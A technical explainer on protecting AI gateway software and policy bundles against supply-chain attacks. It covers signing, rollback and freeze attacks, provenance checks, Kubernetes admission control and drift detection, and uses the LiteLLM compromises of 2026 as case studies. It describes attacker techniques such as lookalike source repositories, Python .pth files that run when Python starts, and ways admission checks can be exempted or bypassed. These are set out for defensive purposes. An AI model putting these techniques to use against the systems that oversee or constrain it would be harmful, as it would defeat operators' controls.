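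A counter also needs a starting point. Companies often run gateways as containers that start with an empty disk, and a gateway with no stored number will accept either revision 41 or 42. Microsoft's proposal has the operator write a minimum version into `trust.yaml`, which helps as long as someone remembers to raise that minimum.

Counters don't help if the attacker withholds the update. If a gateway is running revision 41 when finance approves 42, the attacker can keep it on 41 by blocking 42. Open Policy Agent regularly polls its server for updates, and the server replies "not modified" when there are none. An attacker who controls the server could send that reply indefinitely.

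Expiry times address this. If every policy carries a signed expiry time, a gateway that has received nothing new by then can detect a problem, but only if it keeps checking the clock. agentkernel checks the expiry time when it loads a bundle but not when it decides on a request, so an engine already running would go on applying an expired policy.

### Separate roles for separate keys

Short expiry times mean that somebody has to keep signing the policy. If finance signs a fresh copy every day with its approval key, the key has to sit on a networked machine, where an intruder is most likely to find it.

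The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that grew out of research into security flaws in Linux package managers, solves this by dividing the work among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small metadata file.

| Role | What it signs | Where its key belongs | What a thief could do with enough of its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that count for every role, and how many must sign | Offline | Take over the whole system |
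| Targets | The digests and sizes of approved files | Offline | Approve a malicious policy, though publishing it normally takes the snapshot and timestamp keys too |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline | With the timestamp key, present files together that were never current together |
| Timestamp | The digest and version of the current snapshot | Online, signing automatically | Hide new policies until the other files expire |

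Suppose the invented company adopts TUF, and the same attacker offers revision 41 to a gateway that already has 42. The gateway rejects it because the current targets file doesn't list revision 41's digest. The attacker then offers the old targets file, which approves 41 and has genuine signatures. The gateway rejects that file too, because its version number is lower than the one the gateway has stored.

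A new gateway has no stored version numbers, so the attacker sends it the complete set of old files. But an automatic process signs a new timestamp file often, and each one might be valid for only a day. The old timestamp file has expired, so the gateway stops the update and reports a possible "freeze attack", TUF's term for withheld updates. If the attacker stops answering requests instead, every gateway's timestamp file eventually expires too.

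The snapshot role matters when a company ships its rules and its approver list separately. Without it, an attacker could combine today's rules with last month's list, and both files would have valid signatures.

Each role can also require several signatures. If the targets role needs two out of three keys, someone who steals one key cannot approve a policy with it alone. Open Policy Agent currently allows only one signature per bundle, but SUSE's *Verification configuration format*, written for an upcoming release of its Policy Manager, lets an operator require every signature on a list or a minimum number of them.

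The case for regular re-signing is stronger for a control plane than for ordinary software, because the people a new policy restricts have a reason to keep the old one. For example, an employee who has just lost the power to approve payments gains if the gateways never receive the new list. Sigstore's post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, since it addresses a fairly narrow threat, and that is a fair complaint for ordinary software.

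This complexity is a drawback, however. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a flaw in TUF's own Go implementation, which performed rollback checks incorrectly for every role except root, so an attacker could make clients install older versions. Expiry also depends on a correct clock, so an intruder who can set a gateway's clock back can make it accept expired files. And TUF doesn't specify what an application should do when an update fails. The invented company could keep revision 42 in force and alert someone at once, then hold all payments if nobody has restored updates within a day. Whatever it chooses, it should occasionally offer revision 41 to a test gateway and confirm that the gateway rejects it.

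### Who holds the key

The simplest way to sign is with a long-lived private key stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can sign policies on their own machine indefinitely, and the company may never find out. If it does, it has to configure every gateway to reject the key, then use a new key to re-sign everything it still wants to use. It can't keep accepting signatures dated before the theft, because the thief can backdate new ones.

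Bifrost's *v0.4.0*, a release of AI gateway software for users' devices, reduces the exposure by removing long-lived signing keys from the devices. The server issues signed trust material on request. If it can't, the device's agent won't run on stale material.

A hardware security module, or a cloud key service built on one, protects the key better because it makes signatures without releasing the key. An intruder who gains permission to use the service can still have malicious policies signed, but only while that access lasts, and the service can log each use. Signatures the intruder has already obtained stay valid after access is cut off, so the company also needs a way to reject particular digests. Microsoft's proposal lets an operator add a digest or a key to a local revocation list without waiting for the publisher to act.

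Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing service, lets users sign without keeping long-lived keys. The signing program creates a new key pair. The signer logs in with an existing account, or a build system presents its own identity, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the new public key to that identity. The program signs the artefact and discards the private key. A public transparency log records the signature as evidence that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. NVIDIA warns users who turn the log off that they will have no trusted proof of when anyone signed.

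A verifier then checks for an expected identity instead of an expected key, and must specify that identity precisely. NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification* tells users to require the exact build workflow and the exact release tag. A pattern that accepted any release tag would accept every genuine release NVIDIA has ever signed, so an attacker could roll the software back to an older version. Users should also specify the repository that ran the workflow, because any repository can call this workflow and the resulting certificate would still name the workflow.

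Sigstore leaves almost no key to steal or revoke, but someone who takes over the build system's identity can still obtain valid certificates, and the company then has to find and block whatever they signed. Sigstore also depends on the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log, although an organisation can run its own copies of the last two. A hardware-held key is probably simpler for a company with a handful of gateways and one policy team. Sigstore suits an organisation with many build systems, where long-lived keys would otherwise end up in many places.

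All three arrangements fail if the gateway fetches the verification key from the same place as the artefact. An intruder on the bundle server could write a new policy, sign it with a new key and publish the matching public key beside it. The check would pass, so the signature would give no more protection than a checksum. TUF therefore requires client software to ship with the root keys. Microsoft's proposal fetches a publisher's keys from the publisher's website, but accepts a key only if its fingerprint matches an entry in the operator's `trust.yaml`.

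If the company builds the key into the gateway's image, anyone who can replace the image can replace the key, so something outside the image has to check the image before it starts.

### What a valid signature establishes

Suppose a gateway checks the bundle for revision 42 and finds the signature valid. If the digest function and signature method are sound, the checking program works, and the public key is really the company's, this proves that someone or something able to use the company's private key signed this content at some time before the check. The content can differ from what was signed only in formatting that the canonical form ignores.

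It does not establish:

- that the key's rightful holder made the signature, or that anyone read the policy first
- when the signing happened, unless a log or another trusted party recorded the time
- that the source and the build process behind the content were sound
- that revision 42 is the newest approved version
- that the gateway went on to load revision 42, or is still using it
- anything about the environment variables, secrets, database rows, outside data and command-line options that also affect what the gateway does.

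## Can a properly signed release still be malicious?

Yes. In October 2026, the release pipeline of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, put a genuine signature on a version that stole users' credentials. Attackers had bypassed the pipeline in March to publish two malicious versions, and LiteLLM had rebuilt it to prevent a repeat.

Nobody has reported that either attack changed the rules a gateway enforced. The malware collected credentials. Someone with a gateway's keys for the model providers can call the models directly, bypassing the gateway's rules. So a compromised gateway could enforce revision 42 correctly and still leave the company with much less control than it thinks.

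### March: an upload that skipped the pipeline

Users get LiteLLM as a container image or as a package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On March 24, 2026, at 10:39 UTC, someone uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. Neither came from LiteLLM's release process. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

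The attackers needed only a token, a kind of password for programs, to upload a package. OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), a public security advisory, traces the token's exposure to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds. The source code on GitHub never contained the malicious code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in `proxy_server.py`, a normal part of the gateway. Version 1.82.8 had the same code and a new file, `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files every time it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody started the gateway.

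LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its build installs exact versions of its dependencies from a fixed list, which did not include the two malicious versions. A company that built its own image during those 40 minutes and installed the newest version of LiteLLM would have got the malware.

The attack did a lot of damage in forty minutes. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

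### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM paused all releases, then resumed on March 30 with a new pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, describes several changes, of which four matter here:

- Trusted publishing. LiteLLM no longer keeps a long-lived PyPI token. PyPI instead accepts uploads from one named workflow (an automated script on the build platform), which proves its identity afresh for each release.
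- Signed images. The pipeline signs every container image with Cosign, Sigstore's signing program. At first it used a stored key.
- Fixed tags. Once LiteLLM has published an image under a release tag, nobody can point that tag at a different image.
- Separate repositories. Testing and releasing happen in different places, so a compromised scanner has a harder time reaching the credentials used for releases.

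IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* mentions another safeguard, which was that only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish a release.

These changes were well matched to the March attack. They left no stored token to steal, and an image built outside the pipeline would have lacked a valid signature. But they all protect the pipeline's output or limit access to the pipeline, and none checks that it is building from the right source. SLSA provenance might have helped with that, and Dholakia listed it among the things LiteLLM still planned to add.

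### October: a release from the pipeline itself

On October 21, in the words of LiteLLM's later review, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0.

The company's first explanations, written that day, were partly wrong, and on October 23 it replaced them with a root-cause analysis, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises. In May someone had committed a file containing a master key for an experimental agent platform to a public repository. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked that one. On October 10 the attacker used it to reach the platform and found a GitHub token there with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the single office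 account earlier that week.

The attacker did not change the public source of 1.107.0. According to IT-Administrator, which relies on LiteLLM's account from the first day, the attacker turned off a branch's protection and overwrote the release workflow so that it fetched the source from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. The security firm Socket's analysis, as reported by Help Net Security, supports the early account on the use of the lookalike, because the container image's build records list it as the source.

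The application code seems to have been unchanged. GMO Flatt Security compared the PyPI package with the source LiteLLM tagged 1.107.0 on GitHub and found three files that were only in the package: `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) describes how they ran every time Python started. Even starting Python to check whether the package was installed would have run them.

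Most of the March repairs worked as designed but did not stop the malicious release. The upload to PyPI came from the workflow configured as trusted. The signing step signed the build step's output. Fixed tags stop someone from replacing an old release, but 1.107.0 was a new one, and tags such as `latest` and `main-stable` are supposed to move to new releases. Separate repositories offered little protection against someone with owner-level access to all of them.

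### How far the October release spread

Several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but removing the files took much longer. The package stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Malicious images were available from 11:46 until 13:51 on GitHub's container registry and until 14:20 on Docker Hub. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) publicly described the attack at 13:41, 39 minutes before the images were gone from Docker Hub. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

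The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious PyPI package. LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week. If those are spread evenly, PyPI would have served roughly 235,000 copies while the malicious version was available, so about one in five would have been malicious. The rest presumably went to users who had requested an older version by number. Wiz's count doesn't show how many victims there were, because one build system can download the same package many times a day and the count excludes the container images.

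### Replacing the key

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23. This was necessary, but replacing a key does not invalidate signatures made with the old one. After March, the company had advised users to fetch its public key from a specific commit so that nobody could swap the key. A user who followed this advice and did not update the key after October 23 would reject LiteLLM's new, legitimate images and presumably still accept the malicious one.

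Users also had to decide whether to trust the new key, which came from the same GitHub organisation that the attacker had just controlled. LiteLLM did not report until October 30 that GitHub now showed the commit introducing the key as verified. The company published the key's fingerprint at the same time.

Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, using the short-lived certificates described in the previous section. That month it also opened a private registry for urgent security fixes and reported on a review by the security firm Trail of Bits (LiteLLM, 2026).

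Signing without a stored key would not have stopped the October attack, because the pipeline would have signed 1.107.0 all the same.

### What a provenance record contains

The signature on LiteLLM 1.107.0 correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had made the file, but nothing more. Provenance also describes what the pipeline made it from.

Trail of Bits' *Adding build provenance to Homebrew* (2023) proposed something similar for Homebrew, a program that Mac users rely on for hundreds of millions of software installations a year. The proposal would let users prove that a package came from Homebrew's official build system. It also explains that the provenance record needs a signature because an attacker could otherwise alter it. Such proof would have exposed the March packages, but on its own it would not have exposed the October release, which did come from the official build system.

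Most provenance uses a format from in-toto, an open-source project for recording the steps in making software. An in-toto statement gives the name and digest of one or more artefacts (the subject), then the type of claim, and then the claim itself (the predicate). A signed envelope holds the whole statement. Because the subject includes a digest, nobody can take a truthful statement about one image and attach it to another.

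SLSA provenance is one type of predicate. These are the parts of such a record that a user would check, with the values that the invented company might expect if its gateway were LiteLLM:

| Part of the record | What it contains | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The artefact's name and digest | The digest of the image the company downloaded |
| Builder | The platform that ran the build and vouches for the record | GitHub's hosted build service |
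| Build type | How to interpret the inputs that follow | The type that this platform normally uses |
| External parameters | Inputs that whoever started the build could choose, such as the repository and workflow | LiteLLM's release workflow, with BerriAI/litellm as the source |
| Resolved dependencies | What the build fetched, ideally with digests, including the source commit | The commit behind the release tag |
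| Run details | An identifier for the run, and its start and finish times | No fixed value, but useful in an investigation |

SLSA also grades builds. Its three levels depend on how hard it would be to falsify the record:

- Level 1 requires the producer to supply provenance. It need not have a signature, so it helps people find mistakes but does little against an attacker.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform, rather than a developer's own computer, to generate and sign the provenance. Someone who alters the record after the build will then break the signature.
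- Level 3 requires the platform to keep builds from interfering with each other, and to keep the signing key where the build's own steps cannot reach it. A malicious build script then can't sign a false record for itself.

A high level does not mean the software is safe. Anyone can copy LiteLLM's source into their own GitHub account, add malware and build the result on a level 3 platform. The platform would sign an accurate record of that build, and a user who checked only the signature and the level would accept the malicious software.

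### Comparing the record with what should be there

The user therefore has to decide in advance what the record should contain, and reject anything else. Three of the values should match exactly.

The source repository is the obvious thing to check, since the October build used the wrong one. A program that compares the two names exactly will always detect a single-hyphen difference. A person skimming a build log would probably miss it, and a loose pattern such as "any repository whose name starts with Berri" would accept both.

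If the user accepts records from any builder, an attacker can run their own build service and have it sign records that falsely name BerriAI/litellm as the source. The user therefore has to accept records only from builders they have chosen to trust.

Workflows matter because the correct source can still be built with the wrong script. A repository may have several workflows, including some that outside contributors can trigger or that build with test settings. An attacker could also edit the release workflow to fetch the real source and then add extra files before packaging it.

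Choosing the expected values takes care, because legitimate releases can be inconsistent. LiteLLM warned that the PyPI package and container image for *v1.99.0* came from different commits, although it expected them to work the same way. A company that required one commit for the whole release would have rejected one of them, and its engineers would have had to decide whether it was an attack. If that happens often, someone will eventually switch the check off.

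### Would a strict check have rejected the October release?

The build records named Berri-AI/litellm, so a program comparing them with BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the container image. But that check protects against tampering only if the records were hard to falsify, which remains unclear. Help Net Security, reporting Socket's findings, does not say whether the records were signed. In the spring, LiteLLM had listed SLSA provenance as future work, and public sources do not show whether it had added any by October.

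If the records were unsigned, the wrong name was a lucky clue, because the attacker controlled the workflow and could probably have made it write the right one. If GitHub's build service had generated and signed records that included the source repository, a strict check would have rejected 1.107.0.

Whether signed provenance would include the source repository depends on how LiteLLM arranges its releases. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the commands for checking a recent version, which require a certificate for the `release.yml` workflow on the main branch of a repository named project-releaser. The gateway's source is in a different repository, which the commands do not mention.

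The current check is weaker than it looks. The build platform records which workflow it ran, but if the workflow's script fetches source from somewhere else, the platform may not record that. Even at level 3, SLSA does not require a complete list of what a build fetched. An attacker who overwrote `release.yml` on the main branch, much as the October attacker reportedly overwrote the release workflow, could point it at a lookalike repository and get signatures that pass the published check.

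LiteLLM could close most of this gap by making the source repository an external parameter that the platform records, and telling users to check it. Users could also require the workflow's exact commit instead of just its branch, since an overwritten file would have a different commit. They would then have to update the expected value whenever LiteLLM legitimately changed its workflow.

### What a transparency log adds

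A thief who steals LiteLLM's signing identity could sign one altered image and deliver it only to the invented company, without publishing a release. The signature would be valid, and nobody else would see the image. A transparency log makes this kind of attack harder to hide.

The log's operator computes a digest of every entry, then a digest of each neighbouring pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until one digest, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root. If anyone changes or deletes an old entry, the log no longer matches the signed root. Proving that a particular entry is in the log takes only the digests along its path to the root, about 20 in a log with a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

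If the company's deployment system rejects any signature without a log entry, the thief has to record the signature in the public log. LiteLLM's maintainers can then watch the log for signatures they did not expect.

A log helps expose a malicious release only if somebody is watching it. The log's operator doesn't judge whether the software is malicious, so an entry for LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have looked like any other. It would have helped only if a LiteLLM engineer had seen it and realized that nobody on the team had made a release that morning. The security firms found the malware sooner by examining the package itself.

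In the October attack, a log run by someone else would have been more useful afterwards, during the investigation. LiteLLM said on the first day that the attacker had used one of the stolen accounts to delete the records of the release workflow, which left investigators with less evidence. The attacker could not have deleted entries from an outside log, so investigators would still have had a record of at least what the pipeline signed and when.

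Logs would have helped even less in March, because the attackers never signed the two packages and there would have been no entries to notice. A dishonest or compromised log operator can also show one version of the log to the victim and another to everyone else. To catch this, independent parties have to compare the signed roots they have received.

### Rebuilding from the source

The most direct way to check whether a build pipeline has added something to a release is to repeat the build. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, with the same tools and instructions, gets the same bytes. An outside party can then rebuild the release on its own machines and compare digests. If the digests match, an attacker would have had to compromise both sets of machines in the same way to add anything during the build.

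Many builds are not reproducible. Some insert the current time into the output, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them. Trail of Bits also lists undeclared dependencies and build environments that developers cannot recreate on their own computers. Each of these produces different bytes without any attack, and these harmless differences can hide a malicious change.

A rougher comparison can still work well for Python packages, because much of a package is a copy of its source files. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared the contents of every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching commit in its repository and found no discrepancies. GMO Flatt Security found the three extra files through a similar comparison in October.

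Comparing lists of file names would have revealed `litellm_init.pth` in 1.82.8 and the extra files in October. It would have missed 1.82.7, where the attackers had altered a legitimate file, so the comparison has to include file contents. Comparing contents is becoming harder for LiteLLM because it has been moving parts of its gateway to Rust, a compiled language, and nobody can check a compiled file by comparing it directly with the source.

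A more basic limit is that rebuilding can't detect malware already in the source. The October attacker had owner-level access to every repository and could have put the malware into BerriAI/litellm itself. The provenance would then have named the correct repository, builder and workflow, and an independent rebuild would have matched byte for byte. The attacker may have chosen a lookalike repository because people watch the real one, but that is a guess. A compromised dependency or compiler causes the same problem, since both builds would use it and produce the same malicious result. Provenance and rebuilding are therefore strong evidence that a release came from the published source, but somebody still has to review that source.

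### Waiting before adopting a release

A company can wait a few days before installing any new release, which gives others time to find malicious code in it. GMO Flatt Security runs a service that holds back new PyPI packages for three days, and says that none of its users were harmed by 1.107.0. A one-day wait would have been enough in October, and an hour would have been enough in March.

Waiting before adopting a new release works if outsiders find the problem in time. This is true even when the malware is in the real source or a legitimate key has signed it, because waiting doesn't rely on anything the attacker might control.

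I think attacks would still be discovered even if everyone waited. The security firms that caught 1.107.0 did so by inspecting the package as it appeared, which doesn't require any victims.

The objection that waiting delays security fixes is harder to dismiss. An attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. When announcing its private registry, LiteLLM (2026) argued that AI agents have made this quick enough to matter, and it now plans to give organisations fixes for the worst flaws before publishing them. A company with a fixed three-day wait would be exposed during those days. It could let urgent fixes through early if they pass the other checks, but attackers might well label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

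Malware that does nothing for a month, or that runs only on one company's machines, could also easily go undetected during a three-day wait.

### The checks against both attacks

Some of these checks did not exist for LiteLLM's packages at the time, so the table shows what would have happened if each check had been available and the user had enforced it.

| Check | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
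|---|---|---|
| Pinned digest | Would have stopped it. The new packages had new digests, so existing installations would have stayed on the old version. | Would have stopped it, even where `latest` moved. Anyone who updated the pin during the attack would have pinned the malware. |
| Signature | Would have stopped it if LiteLLM had signed its packages with a key that the attackers did not have. LiteLLM began signing images only afterwards. | Would have passed. The official pipeline signed the release. |
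| Provenance match | Would have stopped it. The official pipeline never ran, so it could not have produced a matching record. | Would have stopped it if signed provenance named the source repository. A check of the workflow's name alone would probably have passed. |
| Independent rebuild | Would have caught it. The source was clean and the packages were not. | Would have caught it. The tagged source lacked the three malicious files. |
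| Waiting period | Would have stopped it. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. | Would have stopped it. The last malicious image was gone in just over two and a half hours. |

The signature is the least effective check here, although it is the one companies are most likely to have. It is still useful because pinning and waiting do not show who made a file, and a signature check would immediately detect a copy that an attacker had altered on a mirror. But a company that relied only on LiteLLM's signature would have been unprotected in October.

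Users could have waited before adopting a release, compared the package with its source and pinned it, all without LiteLLM's help. If the invented company pins a digest on the day of a release, it may be preserving the malware. It would do better to choose a release that has been public for a few days, check its signature and any provenance, compare the package with its tagged source, and only then record the digest as approved.

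## How are unapproved versions kept out, and later changes detected?

Admission control refuses to start software that fails the invented company's conditions. The company needs it because its record of what it approved doesn't stop anyone from starting a different image. Admission control acts only when software starts, so the company also needs a way to find drift in gateways that have been running for hours or weeks.

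### From a start request to a decision

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs across a group of machines (a cluster) and restarts them when they fail. According to Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ*, Kubernetes will run any image it can download. To restrict which images run, a company adds an admission controller, a program that receives each request before Kubernetes acts on it.

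Suppose an engineer asks the company's cluster to start three copies of `gateway:stable`. The check takes five steps:

1. Kubernetes receives the request and sends it to the admission controller.
2. The controller looks up the digest that the tag `stable` points to at that moment, and puts the digest into the request in place of the tag.
3. It fetches the signatures and build attestations for that digest.
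4. It compares them with the company's policy, which lists who may sign and what the provenance must contain.
5. If they match, Kubernetes starts the three copies. If not, it returns an error and starts nothing.

Unless the container starts from the verified digest, someone could point the tag at another image between the check and the start. SUSE leaves it to whoever writes the policy to ensure this. Kubernetes helps by running controllers that can modify a request before those that can only accept or reject it, so the second group checks the final version, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*.

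The strictness of the fourth step depends on how the policies combine. In Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, an image must satisfy every policy that matches its name, but within one policy a signature from any listed signer is enough. A company that listed LiteLLM's new key beside the old one would still have admitted October's malicious release. Rules about an attestation's contents are optional. Without them, the controller checks only that a trusted signer made an attestation of the right type, so provenance naming a lookalike repository would pass.

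Block, a financial technology company, wrote its own controller. It gives the policy the repository, commit and branch each image was built from, so a rule can, for example, require the main branch. Block tests every proposed change to the controller by trying to start a properly signed image, an unsigned one, one signed with the wrong key and one whose build record names the wrong build system. Only the first should start. Without these tests, a controller that admitted every image would appear to work until someone tried to start a bad one.

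The controller has ten seconds to check all the images in a request, so it saves results for up to an hour. If Block withdrew a key at noon, an image that had passed at 11:55 could presumably still start until 12:55.

### Credentials only for approved software

Google runs its own services on an internal system called Borg. Before Borg starts a program, it checks the program against a policy for that service, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented Binary Authorization as Google's practice in November 2025. Changing a policy requires a code review. By default, a policy has three conditions. Google must be able to trace the image to readable source code. The source must be in a set location in Google's repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it. Any configuration supplied at deployment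 must have gone through the same process.

The configuration condition covers command-line options, which an image signature does not. An equivalent rule at the invented company would prevent an engineer from starting the approved gateway image with an unreviewed option that sets the mode to "log only".

Borg's central controller also issues the certificates that services use to prove their identity to each other, and it makes the check before issuing one. An unapproved program therefore can't get the certificate it would need to read user data. The invented company could copy this by issuing certificates only to gateways that pass the check and having its payment system reject requests from anything without one. This would prevent an altered gateway running on someone's laptop from making payments, whereas an ordinary admission controller wouldn't stop it because it protects only one cluster.

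At least once a day, Google also checks the jobs it has started against their current policies. This finds jobs that started under an older policy or through an emergency override. The check notifies the service's owners but does not stop the job. Because it examines what Borg started, it probably wouldn't detect a setting that someone changed inside a running job.

### Models and other downloaded files

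Some gateways use their own model, for example to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Model files are large, and companies often keep them on a separate disk volume that the signature on the gateway's image doesn't cover.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the Model Validation Operator, which checks model files. When Kubernetes creates a pod (one or more containers that run together) with a particular label, the operator adds a container that runs first and verifies the model's signature. If verification fails, the main program never starts.

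The operator checks only pods that have the label, and adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. The main program reads the model after the check finishes, so anyone who can write to the volume could swap the files in between. Sigstore calls the operator alpha software and plans to move the check into admission control itself.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader check called a promotion gate. It would examine models, datasets, packages and container images before they enter any trusted environment, including the one where a company trains its models. Each artefact would arrive with signed claims tied to its digest. These would include training claims, such as which data and code went into a model, and release claims, such as the file format, whether the files contain code, and what network access the program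 needs.

The gate would first reject file formats that can run code as they load. It would then verify any signatures and provenance, scan the files, and optionally use reports from the company's existing security tools. The gate could allow, block or quarantine an artefact. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing, so the team can repackage it or ask for a signature. If a trial run in isolation then shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

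Quarantine seems useful for control planes, since the current gateway can keep running while someone investigates the new one. But Tan and colleagues' paper is a position paper and contains no results. They plan to test the gate against a malicious package, malicious model files and models with hidden backdoors, and to measure delays, false alarms and how often staff can tell from a quarantine record what to do next. They accept that scanning can't reliably find a subtle backdoor, so a model could pass every check and still misbehave.

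### Warnings, exemptions and emergencies

An admission controller can check every image without blocking any. According to VMware, Sigstore's controller has a "warn" mode that issues a warning when an image fails validation but still admits it. This mode is sensible during a rollout, when a mistake in the policy could block every deployment. The gateway's "log only" setting is the same kind of switch, and an auditor should check both.

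Exemptions from deployment checks are harder to see. By default, Sigstore's controller checks only the namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) that have opted in through a label, so removing the label from a namespace exempts everything in it. A policy can also allow all images from a chosen registry without a signature. The controller's default is to refuse images that match no policy, but a setting can allow them. Google allows a more permissive policy, or none, for services that don't handle sensitive data.

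Emergencies need an exemption too, because a broken service may need a fix before anyone can review it. At Google, an engineer can override the check by giving a written justification. The system then logs a reference to the exact code and notifies both the central security team and the service's owners. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* shows that the override in Google's commercial Kubernetes service is a label on the pod. Whoever asks to start a pod can therefore exempt it in the same request. The audit log records these events, and Google Cloud publishes the searches that find them. The invented company should run such a search regularly, because an emergency image can easily stay in production after the emergency.

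### When the checker is unavailable

By default, Kubernetes refuses a request if it can't reach the admission controller. Cisco warns that this can cause outages, for example when Kubernetes moves a program to another machine and can't start it there.

Google Cloud's Kubernetes service lets an image start when the checker is down, and records the reason. The service requests a check every time it creates a pod, including when it automatically replaces a failed one. If it refused to create pods whenever the checker was down, programs that nobody was changing would gradually lose pods, and the remaining ones could fail under the extra traffic. However, the service also stops enforcing the check when the number of requests in a minute exceeds a quota. Google mentions this as a warning to people testing the system, but an attacker could presumably exploit it by submitting a forbidden image repeatedly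 until it started.

Gatekeeper, an admission controller based on Open Policy Agent, also allows requests by default when it is down, and relies on a later audit to find whatever got in. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains how refusing requests while Gatekeeper is down can lock up an entire cluster. If the cluster loses every machine, Gatekeeper goes down too, and Kubernetes can't add a new machine without Gatekeeper's approval. An administrator can fix this by deleting Gatekeeper's registration, which no admission webhook can block because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to such registrations through them. An intruder with the same permission could turn off Gatekeeper's checks in the same way.

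For the invented company, it is probably best to refuse to start the gateway without a check, but to let the cluster's own essential services start without one. Block does something close to this. If its check fails, the start is refused, and staff get an alert if the check fails often enough for the system namespaces to run without it. If the checker is down for an hour, gateways already running keep working, and at worst some payments are late.

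### Comparing the cluster with a repository

Once the gateway is running, the company can compare what the cluster holds with what it approved. Flux and Argo CD, two widely used open-source tools, do this for Kubernetes. Engineers keep files describing the desired state in a Git repository, and the tool repeatedly makes the cluster match them, which is called reconciliation. In an example in Flux's *Kustomization*, Flux checks for drift from that state every ten minutes and corrects it. The document's suggested production settings check every hour. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the tool doesn't undo changes made directly in the cluster by default. With the self-heal option on, it undoes them after about five seconds.

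Suppose someone edits the cluster's description of the gateway so that it uses another image or has an extra environment variable. Flux would normally find the difference and reverse it. But the comparison has some gaps:

- An administrator can suspend Flux, which stops both detection and repair.
- Flux can fill in parts of the files from values stored in the cluster. Someone able to edit those values can change the result without touching the repository.
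- Flux preserves fields that someone adds under one particular tool name, which its documentation gives.

The comparison also depends on the repository being trustworthy. Flux's *Git Repositories* describes an optional check that a trusted author signed the latest commit. That signature covers all the files as they stand, including changes from earlier unsigned commits that the author may never have read. The trusted keys are stored in the cluster, so an intruder who can edit them can add their own.

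The main limitation of Flux and Argo CD is that they compare descriptions of programs without looking inside the programs themselves. If the policy engine downloads its own bundles, the repository might name the correct bundle server while the gateway enforces the wrong policy revision.

### Files on disk and settings in memory

File-integrity checks detect changes to files on the machine. A simple version recomputes the digests of important files every few minutes and compares them with the approved ones. The Linux feature fs-verity instead checks data whenever it is read. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, the system builds a tree of digests for a file, like the tree in a transparency log, and makes the file read-only. It checks the data against this tree, so it would detect changes made directly to the disk. However, fs-verity protects only a file's contents, not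 its name. An intruder with enough access could replace the file with another of the same name, so the gateway also has to compare the file's digest with the approved one.

Neither method would detect an administrator changing the mode through the gateway's management interface, because the file stays the same. To detect this, the company has to examine the settings the program is using. The gateway could collect its current settings, including defaults, environment variables and anything set through the interface, write them in a canonical form and report their digest. It should report the mode separately, so that staff can see at once what has changed.

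The settings in memory and the file on disk should both be compared with the approved values. Comparing them only with each other can miss a change, because some management interfaces write each change back to the file, and the two then match even though both are wrong. The comparison should also cover any lists that the program builds from its data, because LiteLLM's fault in February 2026 was in such a list.

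This is how each check would respond if someone used the management interface to switch the mode to "log only":

| Check | Would it find the change? |
|---|---|
| Admission control | No. Nothing new starts. |
| Google's daily recheck | Probably not. It concerns what Borg started. |
| Flux or Argo CD | Only if the interface stores the mode in a Kubernetes object that the repository also defines. |
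| File digests or fs-verity | Not if the file is unchanged. |
| Settings in memory compared with approved values | Yes, if the gateway reports them truthfully. |

An altered gateway could report the approved digest regardless of its actual settings, so verification requires evidence from another source, such as the machine's hardware.

### Checks on the agent

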